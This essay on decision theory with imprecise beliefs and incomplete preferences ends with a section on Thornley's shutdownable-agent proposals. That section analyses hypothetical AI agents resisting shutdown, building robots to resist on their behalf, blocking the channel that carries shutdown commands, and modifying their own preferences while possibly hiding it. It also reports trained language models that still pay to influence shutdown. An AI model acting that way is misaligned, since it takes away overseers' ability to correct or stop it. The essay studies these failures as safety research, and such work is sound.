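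Ye defends a more general principle. Good's theorem compares learning with not learning, but an agent may also have to choose between two free sources of evidence. Ye's principle is that she should prefer the more informative source if she is certain that she will follow the plan that now seems best among those it makes available. Ye argues that more informative evidence adds plans without removing any.

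Suppose one weather forecast is right 90% of the time and another is right 80% of the time. It may seem that they allow the same plans, such as taking an umbrella if and only if the forecast is for rain. But only someone who sees the better forecast can arrange to have an umbrella on 90% of wet days and just 10% of dry ones. She can also get the results of the worse forecast, by following the better one with probability 7/8 and doing the opposite with probability 1/8. She will then do the right thing with probability

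0.9 × 7/8 + 0.1 × 1/8 = 0.8.

Ye counts one source as more informative than another if adding random noise to its results can reproduce the other's results, but not the reverse. He proves that one source is more informative than another in this sense exactly when it makes at least as many plans available in every decision problem, and more in some. The statistician David Blackwell proved a similar result in 1951.

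Ye's argument works for rules that leave several options admissible, provided that adding options never makes an inadmissible one admissible. Maximality, E-admissibility and gamma-maximin all meet this condition. Levi's optional tie-breaker doesn't, since adding g to a choice between f and the sure 0.4 makes f admissible. The argument therefore doesn't cover an agent who uses the tie-breaker, but she still won't pay to avoid evidence if she chooses among whole plans, because a plan that includes paying is never best on any function.

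### When the best plan ignores the evidence

The best gamma-maximin plan for the urns does not use what the agent learns. Grünwald and Halpern (2004) argue in *When Ignorance is Bliss* that ignoring information is often sensible. In their example, a doctor who must decide whether a patient has flu or tuberculosis learns the patient's address. Tuberculosis may be more common in some parts of the city, but the doctor has no idea which, so many doctors would ignore the address.

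Suppose a patient has either tuberculosis, with probability 1/3, or flu, and any misdiagnosis carries a loss of 1. A doctor who ignores the patient's address diagnoses flu and has an expected loss of 1/3. A doctor who conditions every probability function in her set on the address ends up with a range from 0 to 1 for the probability of tuberculosis, wherever the patient lives. To minimize her worst-case expected loss, she then chooses the diagnosis by tossing a fair coin, which has an expected loss of 1/2 however addresses and diseases are related. Grünwald and Halpern prove that if an agent knows the exact probabilities of the states that matter, and nothing about how the evidence bears on them, no plan has a smaller worst-case expected loss than ignoring the evidence.

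The urn case doesn't quite fit that result, because the agent knows something about how the urn bears on the colour. For example, if black is unlikely in X, it is likely in Y. A later theorem, in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Updating Sets of Probabilities* (Grünwald and Halpern 2008), covers this case. Some plan that ignores the evidence has the best worst case if, for every assignment of probabilities that the credal set allows for the states that matter, the set also contains a function that gives those states the same probabilities and makes the evidence independent of them.

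For the urns, that function is the one on which each urn holds five black marbles. Learning which urn it is doesn't help on that split, so no plan is worth more than 1 there. Betting either way is worth 1 on every split, so no plan has a higher minimum value than this.

The theorem does not apply if the agent knows that X holds at least eight of the ten black marbles. No probability function in her set then makes the urn and the colour independent, and betting only if the urn is X is worth between 1.1 and 1.5. Every remaining function makes the bet favourable if the urn is X and unfavourable if it is Y, so she should use the evidence and will want to once she has it.

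### Two games with a bookmaker

Gamma-maximin recommends betting at the start and staying out later. Grünwald and Halpern explain the difference by treating each recommendation as the right answer to a different game. In both games, an opponent picks a probability function from the agent's set and gains whatever she loses. The opponent picks before anyone sees the evidence in the first game, and after both players see it in the second.

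Suppose the opponent is a bookmaker who fills the urns. If he must fill them before the coin is tossed, no division of the marbles makes it bad to bet on both urns. If he can wait until he knows which urn the coin picked, he will put ten white marbles in it, and the agent should not bet. Grünwald and Halpern prove that in an equilibrium of the first game the agent follows the plan that has the best worst case at the start, and that in an equilibrium of the second she follows the recommendation she gets after updating. In the second game, the chance to learn which urn was picked can leave her worse off, because the bookmaker learns it too and may gain more from it.

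In the urn problem, the marbles are already in the urns when the coin lands. An agent who stays out no matter which urn she learns it is is protecting herself against someone who can move them. This seems to me the most convincing reason for a gamma-maximin agent to keep to her plan, though it doesn't show that she was right to consider only worst cases. Grünwald and Halpern acknowledge that most agents face no opponent, and that they choose by the worst case only because all they know is that the true probability function is in the set.

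### Being free to ignore the result

Iskandar proves that under gamma-maximin, the value of information can't be negative if the available policies include every policy that takes the same act whatever the result. He presents this as a result his framework needs, not as a new general theorem. He also gives an example of what can happen without them.

Two hidden digits are each 0 or 1. An agent can do nothing, which pays 0, or take a bet that pays 1 if the digits match and loses 1 if they differ. She thinks each digit is as likely to be 0 as 1, but her credal set includes one function on which the digits certainly match and another on which they certainly differ. Without more information, she does nothing. Now suppose she will see the first digit, and must bet if it has one value and do nothing if it has the other. Either plan pays 1/2 on average if the digits match and −1/2 if they differ,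 so the information is worth −1/2 to her.

A sophisticated gamma-maximin agent is in a similar position in the urn problem. She knows that she won't bet, so the only policy open to her that ignores the result is staying out, and the theorem's condition fails. Iskandar thinks the condition holds when an organisation is deciding which research to fund, because it is always free not to act on inconclusive results. But in the urn problem the agent needs to be free to act despite a result that makes her doubtful, which is harder to assume. A health service could secure that freedom by announcing in advance what it will do after each possible trial result and then sticking to the announcement.

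Evaluating whole policies can also make information seem too valuable. Iskandar considers an agent who must take one of two acts. The first wins 1 in one state and loses 1 in the other, and the second does the reverse. Her probability for the first state could be anything from 0 to 1. Without information, the lowest expected value of either act is −1. If she learns the state, she gets 1. Gamma-maximin therefore gives the information a value of 2, though its value is at most 1 under every probability function in her set. The excess disappears if she can toss a fair coin to choose between the acts, since that gives her an expected value of 0 without the information, whatever the probability of each state.

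### Why keep to the plan?

Under resolute choice, the gamma-maximin agent bets after learning the urn, even though she would then rather stay out. Ye describes the disagreement about whether she should. David Gauthier, Mark Machina and Edward McClennen think a rational person treats all her future decisions as one problem, settles on the best plan and follows it. It seems inconsistent to think it best to bet if the urn is X, learn that it is X, and then not bet. Patrick Maher and Seidenfeld think she should treat each later choice as the start of a new problem. Resolute choice can require her to do what she doesn't want to, which many philosophers consider irrational. Ye suggests the dispute may depend on whether an agent is one person who lasts through time or a series of selves with separate interests, but he takes no side.

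In the urn problem, the conflict comes from a possibility that the agent has ruled out. If she learns that the urn is X, the bet is worth −1 according to the function that puts no black marbles in X. Her plan was safe because the same function makes the bet worth 3 if the urn is Y. To keep to the plan, she must count what she would have won with Y as a reason to bet, although she now knows that the urn is X. A critic can object that this is irrelevant to what she should do now. She can reply that it was relevant when she made the plan, and that she has learned nothing she hadn't already allowed for.

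Agents with incomplete preferences don't face this difficulty. Suppose an agent plans to take a after E, but another act b would then be better on every function. If every function gives E a positive probability, replacing a with b would have improved the plan on every function from the start, so maximality would have excluded the original plan. An admissible plan therefore never contains an act that is inadmissible when she has to choose it. The same is true under E-admissibility, because a plan that is best on one function contains only acts that are best on that function when she chooses them. She may not prefer the planned act to an alternative, but she won't prefer the alternative, so resolute choice requires her to remember the plan but never to act against her preferences.

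Ye's principle also helps agents who doubt they will update properly. In Neth's example, Ann refuses to see the first toss of a fair coin because she might commit the gambler's fallacy and take a bad bet. If she is certain she will follow her plan, she can look and take the safe bet anyway. When the coin has an unknown bias, she can plan to make the moderate bet on whichever side she sees, which is worth 1/3.

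The principle applies even when the agent's possible pieces of evidence overlap. Ye's version of the unmarked clock has four positions, and a glance rules out only the position opposite the true one. The agent can bet on an even or an odd position, winning 40 cents or losing 60. If she conditions on what she sees and bets accordingly, she always loses. But she could plan to make the opposite bet, which earns her 20 cents on average if she identifies her evidence correctly 80% of the time. Following her updated beliefs would then lose her 40 cents on average.

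All of this depends on her being certain that she will keep to the plan, and someone who fears that she will reason badly may also fear that she will abandon it. Ye suggests that she could use a commitment device, or something that stops her from reconsidering. A device that makes the choice for her, like the computer that the bettor programs to bet in Ahmed and Salow's example, would protect her from her later self by leaving that self no choice to make.

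### Rules that use memory

An agent with incomplete preferences can keep to a plan without acting against those preferences, so a choice rule might protect her just by making her consider the past. Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) proposes such a rule, called dynamic strong maximality. The agent considers the plans that are still available and acceptable to her now, and chooses one that was not less acceptable than any of the others at an earlier point.

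Richard Bradley (2015) proposed strong maximality in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*. He argues that rational preferences need not be complete, or even transitive, as long as they are Suzumura consistent, meaning that no cycle of preferences contains a strict one. He shows that this condition is necessary and sufficient for there to be a strongly maximal option. The preferences in the urn and box examples are transitive, so I will use ordinary maximality to test Petersen's rule on them.

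Petersen's rule handles successive swaps well. If an agent has swapped A for B and can now swap B for A − $1, maximality permits either choice. But at the start, when she could have kept A, ending up with A − $1 was unacceptable and ending up with B was acceptable, so the rule requires her to keep B. It also prevents an endless series of swaps in which she loses ten cents each round.

Petersen distinguishes two kinds of protection. An agent is unexploitable if her preferences never compel her to accept a sure loss. She is opportunistic if she meets the stronger condition of never accepting a sure loss or passing up a sure gain. Maximality alone permits an agent to lose a dollar through the swaps but doesn't require it, so she needs a new rule to be opportunistic but not to be unexploitable.

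The two boxes with a holiday voucher in each are a harder test. The agent can again look inside for free, or pay 50 cents to choose without looking. These are her plans if she looks, with the extra dollar in the right-hand box:

| Plan | After heads | After tails | Acceptable at the start? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right-hand box either way | B + $1 | A + $1 | Yes |
| A either way | A | A + $1 | Yes |
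| B either way | B + $1 | B | Yes |
| Left-hand box either way | A | B | No |

Paying 50 cents and taking the right-hand box is also unacceptable, because it is worse on every function than looking and then taking that box. So if she applies the rule to whole plans at the start, she will look rather than pay to stay ignorant.

But the rule doesn't guarantee that she will then avoid the plan in the last row. If she sees heads, taking the left-hand box fits the acceptable plan of taking A either way. If she sees tails, it fits the acceptable plan of taking B either way. She can therefore take the left-hand box whatever she sees, although she rejected that plan at the start. Remembering which plans were acceptable won't stop her, because only one of the two cases ever happens. She also needs to remember which acceptable plan she picked, and keep to it. Similarly, in the urn case, staying out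 on X fits the plan of betting only on Y, and staying out on Y fits the plan of betting only on X.

People who agree with Bales and colleagues that the agent may take the left-hand box unseen won't mind this, because she never ends up with something she likes less than what she turned down. Those who think she must take the dollar need the stricter version of the rule.

A commenter on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* objected that the rule merely moves all of the trammelling to the first step. An agent is trammelled if her earlier choices restrict her later ones until she acts as though her preferences were complete. The objection seems right about the stricter version of the rule in a single problem. An agent who settles on taking A either way acts throughout as though A were worth at least a dollar more than B. But she could have settled on B, and she may do so the next time she faces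 the boxes. How much freedom she keeps depends on how far ahead she plans. If one plan covers every choice she will ever make, she settles all of them when she adopts it.

### Changing the beliefs

A gamma-maximin agent could instead keep choosing one step at a time and change her credal set. She refuses to learn which urn it is because her worst case after learning it is X comes from a different probability function than her worst case after learning it is Y. If her set also contained a function that combined the two, the bet would look as bad before she learned the urn as it does afterwards.

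The economists Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider described sets of this kind in 2003 and called them rectangular. If the agent takes the probabilities of the possible results from one function in a rectangular set, and the probabilities given each result from other functions in it, the combination is also in the set. Grünwald and Halpern show that if a set is rectangular, some plan with the best worst case at the start also has the best worst case after each result. The agent's later choices then fit her plan, and she has no reason to avoid the evidence.

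To make the set rectangular in the urn problem, she has to combine "X holds no black marbles" with "Y holds no black marbles", and "X holds ten" with "Y holds ten". Her probability for black becomes

½ × (any value from 0 to 1) + ½ × (any value from 0 to 1),

so it ranges from 0 to 1 before she learns anything. There is no dilation, because the range is already as wide as it can be. The bet's lowest value is now −1 from the start, so she stays out whether or not she learns the urn, and she wouldn't pay to avoid learning it.

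She has stopped paying, but she has also given up a bet she had good reason to accept. Although she knows that ten of the twenty marbles are black, the new set includes functions on which none are black. She gets 0, whereas the agent who pays 0.25 to stay ignorant gets a bet worth 0.75. Similarly, in Problem 1 she would have to give up her judgement that the coin is independent of the state. The value of m would then range from 0.25 to 0.75 before the toss, and she would no longer buy it for 0.40. She would look at the coin and keep the 0.05.

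Whether a set is rectangular also depends on what the agent might learn. If nobody will tell her which urn the coin picked, her original set is already rectangular, and she can give black a probability of exactly 0.5. If someone offers to tell her, she must widen this to the range from 0 to 1 to keep the set rectangular, even though the offer is no evidence about the marbles. It is hard to see why the offer alone should make her earlier belief about the marbles unjustified.

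Rectangularity also doesn't help an agent who uses Bradley and Steele's extended maximality. Mrs Black's function, on which all ten black marbles are in X, is still in the set. On that function, learning doesn't dominate paying a moderate fee to avoid it, so the agent may still pay.

She could take the same approach to the two boxes, where the probabilities are exact and the gaps come from her values. She would have to allow utility functions on which A is better than B if the coin lands heads and worse if it lands tails. She would then have no preference between the boxes before looking, so looking couldn't make her worse off. But she would in effect be saying that it can matter which side of the coin gives her which holiday, and Francis and Gustafsson's argument about apples, oranges and poison was aimed at that point.

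### Deferring to a better-informed self

Das explains the conflict between credal sets and the value of evidence differently. He argues that it arises when an agent's way of updating violates a weak reflection principle, and he calls such inquiries unreflective. According to Ye, Das proposes a decision rule for agents with imprecise beliefs and claims that free evidence is always worth having only for agents who follow it. His norm concerns an agent's choices over time, so he, like defenders of resolute choice, has to explain why an earlier point of view should have authority over a later one.

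The diagnosis also depends on what it takes for an agent's present beliefs to reflect her later ones. If her present range of probabilities must match her later range, dilation violates reflection, as it did with White's painted coin. Molinari thinks this is the wrong test and proposes two others, under which agents with credal sets always defer to their better-informed selves. He suggests that they value evidence in this sense, even though they may sometimes pay to avoid it.

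An agent finds a bet desirable if it has positive expected value on every probability function in her set. Under Strong Total Trust, she defers to someone if she finds any bet desirable on the supposition that this person does. Under Weak Total Trust, she only has to not find the other side of the bet desirable on that supposition.

Molinari proves that an agent who conditions every function in her set has Strong Total Trust in her later self, and so Weak Total Trust. He assumes that the possible results form a partition and that every function gives every possibility positive probability. Suppose there are three possible results, and she would find a bet desirable after the first or the second but not after the third. On each function, the bet has positive expected value given the first result and given the second, so it has positive expected value given that one or the other occurs. So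 she now finds the bet desirable on the supposition that her later self will.

He rejects a stronger principle, Identity Reflection, which requires her to adopt an expert's entire credal set on the supposition that the expert has it. Updating by conditioning satisfies this principle too, but the principle doesn't let her defer to experts who are unsure of their own expertise. Suppose that exactly one of three possibilities is true, and that each of three scientists gives a different one a probability of 0.8 and the other two 0.1 each. She wants to defer to whichever scientist is most accurate. If she learns that this is the one who favours the first possibility, she can infer that the first possibility is true and should be certain of it, but Identity Reflection requires her to give it a probability of 0.8. Strong Total Trust allows her to defer here.

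Molinari also explains his principle in terms of a sealed box. The agent picks a default option. The box contains the alternative if her better-informed self would prefer it, and the default otherwise. Strong Total Trust requires her to prefer the box to the default whenever the box might contain the alternative. For example, if she knows that X holds at least eight black marbles and betting is the default, the box contains the bet if the urn is X and nothing if it is Y. The box is worth between 1.1 and 1.5 to her, compared with 1 for betting without knowing which urn it is.

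In the original urn problem, her better-informed self has no preference between betting and staying out, so the box always contains the bet and is worth exactly 1. She defers to her better-informed self, but this has no effect on whether she should learn the urn. The box gives her the default whenever her later self has no preference, but without the box her later self has to choose and may stay out. She can therefore trust every preference she would have after learning and still pay to avoid the choices she would make when she has no preference.

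The gamma-maximin agent differs because she will prefer to stay out on either urn. If the box contains what she will prefer, it is worth 0 to her, while betting now is worth 1, so she doesn't defer to her better-informed self about this choice. Molinari concedes that supporters of gamma-maximin may not accept his account of which bets are desirable, but he thinks there are independent reasons to reject their rule.

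## AI agents designed with preference gaps

Some researchers want to give AI systems preference gaps so that people can switch the systems off. In *The Shutdown Problem*, Thornley (2024) seeks an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to cause or prevent the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. He proposes training agents to lack a preference between any two trajectories of different lengths. A trajectory is one possible course of the agent's operation, and its length is the number of time steps before shutdown.

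It is hard to keep an agent with complete preferences neutral about shutdown. If it is indifferent between a short trajectory and a long one, any improvement to the long one makes the agent prefer it, and the agent may then resist shutdown. Any improvement to the short one gives it a reason to seek shutdown. A preference gap can persist despite such improvements, and in Thornley's design no improvement, however large, makes the agent prefer a trajectory of one length to a trajectory of another. The agent can still be useful because it can have almost any preferences between trajectories of the same length.

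Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, works out the decision theory for agents with preferences only between same-length trajectories (POST). The paper defines preference by behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it always chooses X over Y, and it lacks a preference if it sometimes chooses each.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) agrees with Thornley that safe AI needs incomplete preferences. It treats shutdown as a special case of an assistance game, in which a robot tries to satisfy a person's preferences and learns about them from her signals. Each act comes with an instruction to shut down or not, and one requirement is that preferences over acts and preferences over shutdown don't depend on each other.

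### Why such an agent allows shutdown

Thornley imagines an agent that cares only about making paperclips. It can allow shutdown or use resources to resist. Resisting reduces its output by one paperclip but makes a late shutdown much more likely.

| | Early shutdown | Late shutdown | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1 (probability 0.9) | 3 (probability 0.1) | 1.2 |
| Resist | 0 (probability 0.1) | 2 (probability 0.9) | 1.8 |

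An agent that maximises expected paperclips resists shutdown, but only because resisting makes late shutdown more likely. Allowing shutdown yields one more paperclip whether shutdown comes early or late. An agent with no preference between early and late shutdown therefore has no reason to give up that paperclip to change the odds. Thornley compares this to a customer in an ice cream shop who gets a free flavour by spinning a wheel. If she has no preference between the flavours, she won't bribe the seller to bias the wheel.

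He turns this into a condition called Neutrality. Suppose two lotteries give positive probability to the same lengths. If the first is at least as good as the second given each length, and better given some length, the agent always chooses the first. Resisting shutdown nearly always uses resources that the agent could have spent on its goals, so Neutrality nearly always rules out resisting.

### Evidence that leaves the length alone

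Good's theorem applies when the agent knows how long it will run. Thornley assumes that the agent's preferences over trajectories of the same length satisfy the standard axioms, including completeness and independence. An agent that is sure it will be shut down at step five is therefore an ordinary expected-utility maximiser, and it will accept any free evidence about how best to make paperclips in five steps.

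The agent might pay to avoid evidence about which option leads to which length. Hare's two boxes can illustrate this. Suppose a fair coin puts a short trajectory in one box and a long one in the other, and the right-hand box also holds a dollar. Before looking, the right-hand box is a dollar better given either length, so Neutrality requires the agent to take it. If the agent looks and becomes certain of the contents, it chooses at random between the short trajectory and the long one. If it is equally likely to choose either, it gets the dollar only half the time, whichever length it ends up with. Neutrality then requires it to pay any fee below 50 cents to avoid looking.

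Thornley argues that a competent agent never faces such a choice. An agent that gives some length a probability of zero can never raise that probability by conditioning, so a competent agent always gives every possible length some chance under every option. Even if looking leaves it 99% sure of what each box holds, the right-hand box is still a dollar better given either length, so the agent takes it and has no reason to avoid looking.

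Evidence about the lengths themselves is harder to deal with. Neutrality often doesn't settle what to do when one option is better for a short run and another is better for a long one. Suppose an agent can earn a user $1 now, or invest and earn her $3 at the next step if it is still running. Investing is worse if shutdown comes first and better otherwise, so Neutrality permits both. An agent that chose at random in all such cases would be of limited use, so Thornley adds a stronger condition.

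### Neutrality+

Thornley summarises Neutrality+ as maximising expected utility while ignoring the probabilities of the lengths. In the exact version, the agent always chooses X over Y if

1. X and Y give positive probability to the same finite set of lengths, and
2. the sum of uₗ(Xₗ) over those lengths is greater than the sum of uₗ(Yₗ).

Here Xₗ is what X offers if the length is l, and uₗ is the agent's utility function for trajectories of that length. The investment is worth 0 + 3 = 3 and the immediate dollar is worth 1 + 1 = 2, so the agent invests.

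The sum includes neither the probabilities of the lengths nor explicit weights, but trainers can set weights through the scales of the utility functions. If they train the agent to be indifferent between an even chance of an extra dollar in a short run and an even chance of an extra dollar in a long run, a dollar counts equally in both. To treat one length as half as likely as another, the agent must value $1 at the first length as much as 50 cents at the second. Trainers must also check that they have produced a tie rather than a gap, so they add a small improvement to one side and train the agent to choose that side every time, the same test as the law firm's £500 raise in the graduate's case.

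The resulting agent has complete preferences over all lotteries with the same possible lengths. If Thornley is right that a competent agent always faces such lotteries, its gaps never appear as missing preferences after training. Instead, they make it ignore how likely each length is. Bradley and Steele's theorem that incomplete preferences never require an agent to refuse evidence is therefore no reassurance here. Neutral agents violate the independence axiom, as Thornley acknowledges, which makes them closer to the gamma-maximin agent than to one who uses maximality.

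### A signal about length

The weights stay the same whatever the agent learns. This constructed example, which is not Thornley's, shows the effect. An agent will run for either a short or a long time, and it gives each length a weight of 1/2, so a dollar counts equally in both. A reading is high with probability 0.9 if the run is short and 0.1 if it is long. The agent can agree to an investment that takes effect only if the reading is high, in which case the agent loses 1 in a short run and gains 3 in a long one. It may agree before or after seeing the reading, and nothing it does affects how long it runs.

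| | Short run (weight 1/2) | Long run (weight 1/2) | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invest, judged after a high reading | −1 | 3 | 1 |
| Invest, judged before the reading | 0.9 × −1 = −0.9 | 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 | −0.30 |
| Don't invest | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the agent doesn't see the reading, the investment is worth −0.30 and the agent declines it. If it sees a high reading, the investment is worth 1 and the agent takes it. An agent that can predict this assigns looking a value of −0.30 and will pay any fee below 0.30 to avoid the reading. The reading is free evidence by Good's definition, but the agent is required to refuse it. An agent that satisfied only the weaker Neutrality would be permitted to refuse, because refusing is better if the run is short and worse if it is long.

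Good's proof writes the present value of an act as an average of its values after each result. With fixed weights, the value of act A beforehand is the sum over lengths of

weight of l × [p(E₁ | l) × uₗ(A | E₁) + p(E₂ | l) × uₗ(A | E₂) + …]

while its value after E₁ is the sum over lengths of

weight of l × uₗ(A | E₁).

If every length makes E₁ equally probable, p(E₁ | l) is a single number that factors out of the sum, and the same goes for the other results. The proof then works as usual. So if evidence is independent of length, and stays independent whatever the agent plans to do, the agent never pays to avoid it. If the evidence depends on length, the first sum contains a factor that the second lacks. The second sum lacks it for any choice of uₗ, so changing the scales doesn't help.

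According to Thornley, agents that satisfy Neutrality+ behave like expected-utility maximisers who are certain that they can't affect how likely each length is. This is right for a single choice, but a real maximiser with that certainty would still learn from the reading. If its initial probability of a short run were 1/2, a high reading would raise it to 0.9. The investment would then be worth −0.9 + 0.3 = −0.6, so the maximiser would decline it and have no reason to avoid looking.

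### Thornley's own example

Neutral agents are also required to refuse free information in an example that Thornley uses to show that they violate independence. A fair coin decides whether the agent gets lottery Z or chooses between X and Y. The amounts are the user's total earnings.

| | Shutdown after one step | Shutdown after two steps |
|---|---|---|
| X | $1 (probability 0.8) | $6 (probability 0.2) |
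| Y | $1 (probability 0.2) | $5 (probability 0.8) |
| Z | never | $1 (certain) |

If the agent learns that it may choose between X and Y, it takes X, which is as good as Y in a one-step run and a dollar better in a two-step run. If it has to choose before the toss, it picks Y. X with Z and Y with Z both give $1 in a one-step run, but in a two-step run X with Z averages about $1.83, because Z accounts for most of the two-step runs, while Y with Z averages about $2.78.

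This is the pattern in Wakker's argument about independence. The agent will pay to choose before it learns how the coin landed, up to about 47 cents with equal weights. Thornley introduces the example because of a different worry, that agents might change their own preferences to escape money pumps.

### What refusal would cost

Most measurements would give the agent no reason to avoid them. In the constructed example, suppose the reading is high with probability x if the run is short and 1 − x if it is long. Investing is then worth (3 − 4x)/2 beforehand, so the agent has a reason to avoid the reading only if x is above 0.75. For the agent to have such a reason, the evidence must strongly indicate when shutdown will come, and the act must be good for runs of one length and bad for runs of another.

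Evidence of that kind might still be common in practice. A failed safety test, a run of customer complaints or a cancelled budget can each suggest that a system won't run for much longer, and each also matters to its work. An agent that satisfied Neutrality+ could have a reason to avoid reading any of these. Its operators could force it to read them, but that wouldn't make it use them well. In the example, an agent that sees the reading loses 0.30 on average if short and long runs really are equally likely, whereas one that pays a fee of 0.10 to avoid it loses only 0.10.

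Thornley already accepts a larger loss of usefulness from ignoring length. In one of his cases, an agent can earn a user $1 by working or $2 by stealing, and will earn her $100 more at the next step if it is still running. It has a 99% chance of continuing if it works and a 1% chance if it steals. The agent steals because stealing earns a dollar more given either length, even though the user can expect about $100 if it works and $3 if it steals. He replies that operators can shut down an agent like this and train it to care about not stealing. This reply works less well for refused evidence, because the agent that avoids the reading has no specific faulty goal for trainers to correct.

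Refusing evidence isn't a way of resisting shutdown if it doesn't change how long the agent runs. But if the reading arrives through the same channel as the operators' shutdown command, an agent that blocks the channel avoids both. Thornley argues for shutdownability on the assumption that, for any given run length, the resources an agent uses to resist shutdown bring it no benefit. Blocking the channel would bring a benefit when the run is short, because it would prevent a bad investment. If the agent could avoid the reading with fewer resources, such as by leaving it unopened, it would prefer that.

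Thornley discusses a related weakness, which arises when the time of shutdown is itself evidence of how powerful the agent is. Suppose allowing shutdown gives 1 paperclip if shutdown comes early and 3 if it comes late, while resisting gives 0 and 10. Resisting gives more in a late shutdown because an agent that has resisted successfully learns that it is powerful. With equal weights on early and late shutdown, resisting scores 10 and allowing shutdown scores 4, so Neutrality+ requires the agent to resist. Thornley answers that success after a feeble attempt would be even stronger evidence of power, so the agent would prefer to put very little effort into resisting. In his numbers, the feeble attempt is worth 11 and makes a late shutdown only 0.0001 more likely than allowing shutdown would. That seems a fair reply if a feeble attempt is available and gives the agent as much evidence as he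 supposes.

### Keeping to a plan

An agent could look at the reading safely if it planned not to invest and kept to the plan. Thornley recommends this strategy, called resolute choice, as a defence against money pumps for agents with incomplete preferences. He sets aside the dispute about whether it is rational, because designers only need to know whether they can train an agent to do it.

But resolute choice would cause trouble elsewhere in Thornley's argument. He considers an agent that will see a coin toss. On heads, it will earn nothing more and will shut down late. On tails, it will probably shut down early, but will earn $3 if it survives. Before the toss, the agent can build a robot that will resist shutdown on its behalf after tails. (Thornley writes "heads", but his probabilities fit only tails.) If shutdown comes early, the user gets $2 with or without the robot. If it comes late,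 she gets $2.50 on average without the robot and $3.33 with it, because the robot raises the share of late shutdowns that follow tails. So the agent builds the robot if it costs less than about 42 cents, but not if it costs a dollar.

Thornley isn't very worried by this. Without a robot, the agent won't resist after it sees tails, because resisting then would leave it worse off at every length. So it has to bind itself in advance, and people can make that expensive. But a resolute agent doesn't need a robot. If resisting after tails costs less than about 58 cents, planning to resist is better at the start than planning to allow shutdown, and a resolute agent would carry out that plan.

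An agent that chooses afresh at each step allows shutdown after the toss but pays to avoid the reading, while a resolute agent accepts the reading but may resist shutdown after the toss. Designers might try to make an agent resolute about everything except shutdown, but they would then have to teach it what counts as resisting. Thornley prefers to train agents on lengths because the concept of resisting is too complicated to teach reliably.

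His description of neutral agents suggests another design, in which the agent changes its weights when it gets a signal but treats the lengths as unaffected by its actions. This agent would decline the investment after a high reading and would have no reason to avoid the reading. The coin toss is harder, because how strongly tails indicates an early shutdown depends on whether the agent would resist. The designers would have to fix the strength of that evidence, perhaps at what it would be if the agent always allowed shutdown. It is unclear whether training could teach the agent such a rule.

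### The pressure to complete the gaps

An agent that would give something up to avoid information has a reason to change itself. In 2019 John Wentworth argued that an agent with incomplete preferences, such as one that won't trade anchovy pizza for mushroom or mushroom for anchovy, isn't necessarily making a mistake. Wentworth and Lorell (2023) retract this in *Why Not Subagents?*. They argue that incomplete preferences lead to dominated strategies, and that a system with such preferences can do strictly better, even by its original preferences, if it makes a contract with itself, precommits, or modifies itself so that its preferences are more complete. If they are right, capable agents will tend to lose their preference gaps.

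In a comment on *Why Not Subagents?*, Thornley replies that the paper considers only one decision rule, under which the agent turns down a trade if any of its utility functions ranks the new option below what it has. The rule is myopic because it ignores how the agent got where it is. Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* also disputes the argument of *Why Not Subagents?*, using his rule about remembering earlier plans.

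These replies show that an agent with gaps can avoid those losses. They don't help the agent with the reading, which already has complete preferences over the lotteries it faces and loses because its weights ignore what it has learned. Thornley concedes that an agent might modify its preferences for a reason like this. In the example with X, Y and Z, it could come to prefer Y to X, and it would then resist shutdown whenever resisting leads to Y and allowing shutdown leads to X.

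The simplest modification would be to make the agent an expected-utility maximiser that takes the probabilities of the lengths into account. As shown above, such an agent declines the investment after a high reading and pays nothing to avoid the reading. But in the paperclip case, it compares 1.2 with 1.8 and resists shutdown. The original agent's indifference to probabilities makes it both pay to avoid the reading and allow shutdown, so completing its preferences in this way removes the safety property along with the fee.

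Thornley gives several reasons not to expect this. Modifying its own preferences is likely to be difficult for an agent and to use up resources, and people can make it more so. A neutral agent has no preference about being caught and shut down early, so it will use the method that takes the fewest resources, which people are likely to be able to notice. And if it can modify itself easily, few options are better for it than making itself shut down at once unless the news is extremely good, because the news is then good whenever it runs for longer. He calls that outcome benign, although such an agent would be useless. His argument that people would notice seems the most convincing, but it depends on the agent already being neutral. If training had only made it roughly neutral, it might have some reason to hide what it was doing.

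### What trained agents have done

In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) tested the training method on simple agents that moved around small grids, collected coins and could step on a button that delayed shutdown. They used a reward function called DReST, which gives an agent less reward for repeatedly choosing trajectories of the same length. The agent can't observe or remember which lengths it chose before, so it can't alternate between them and does best by choosing at random.

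The researchers scored each agent on neutrality and usefulness. The neutrality score is higher the more evenly an agent spreads its choices over the possible lengths, and highest if the agent is equally likely to bring about each one (*Revisiting the shutdown problem*, 2026). The usefulness score is higher the closer an agent comes to collecting as many coins as it could have at each length. Thornley and colleagues report that the agents learned to be both neutral and useful. The neutrality score measures whether an agent has a preference gap between trajectories, but not whether it satisfies Neutrality or Neutrality+, which concern choices between lotteries.

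In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) extended the method to deep reinforcement-learning agents and to two language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The reinforcement-learning agents were more useful than agents trained with a conventional reward, by 11% with the PPO algorithm and 18% with A2C. The language models came close to maximum usefulness.

The researchers also gave the language models a kind of problem that they had not met in training, where they could pay a cost to influence when shutdown occurred. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* gives these results:

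| | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability of influencing shutdown | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| Share of prompts where influencing it was the likeliest choice | 0.59 | 0.01 | 0.53 | 0.00 |

The first row is closer to what Neutrality requires than the second, which looks like a near-complete success. An agent that satisfied Neutrality would never pay to influence shutdown, so both averages should have been zero. After training, the models still chose to pay with a probability of roughly a quarter. It is encouraging that the training carried over to problems with costs at all, but the models are small, and more capable ones may not generalise in the same way.

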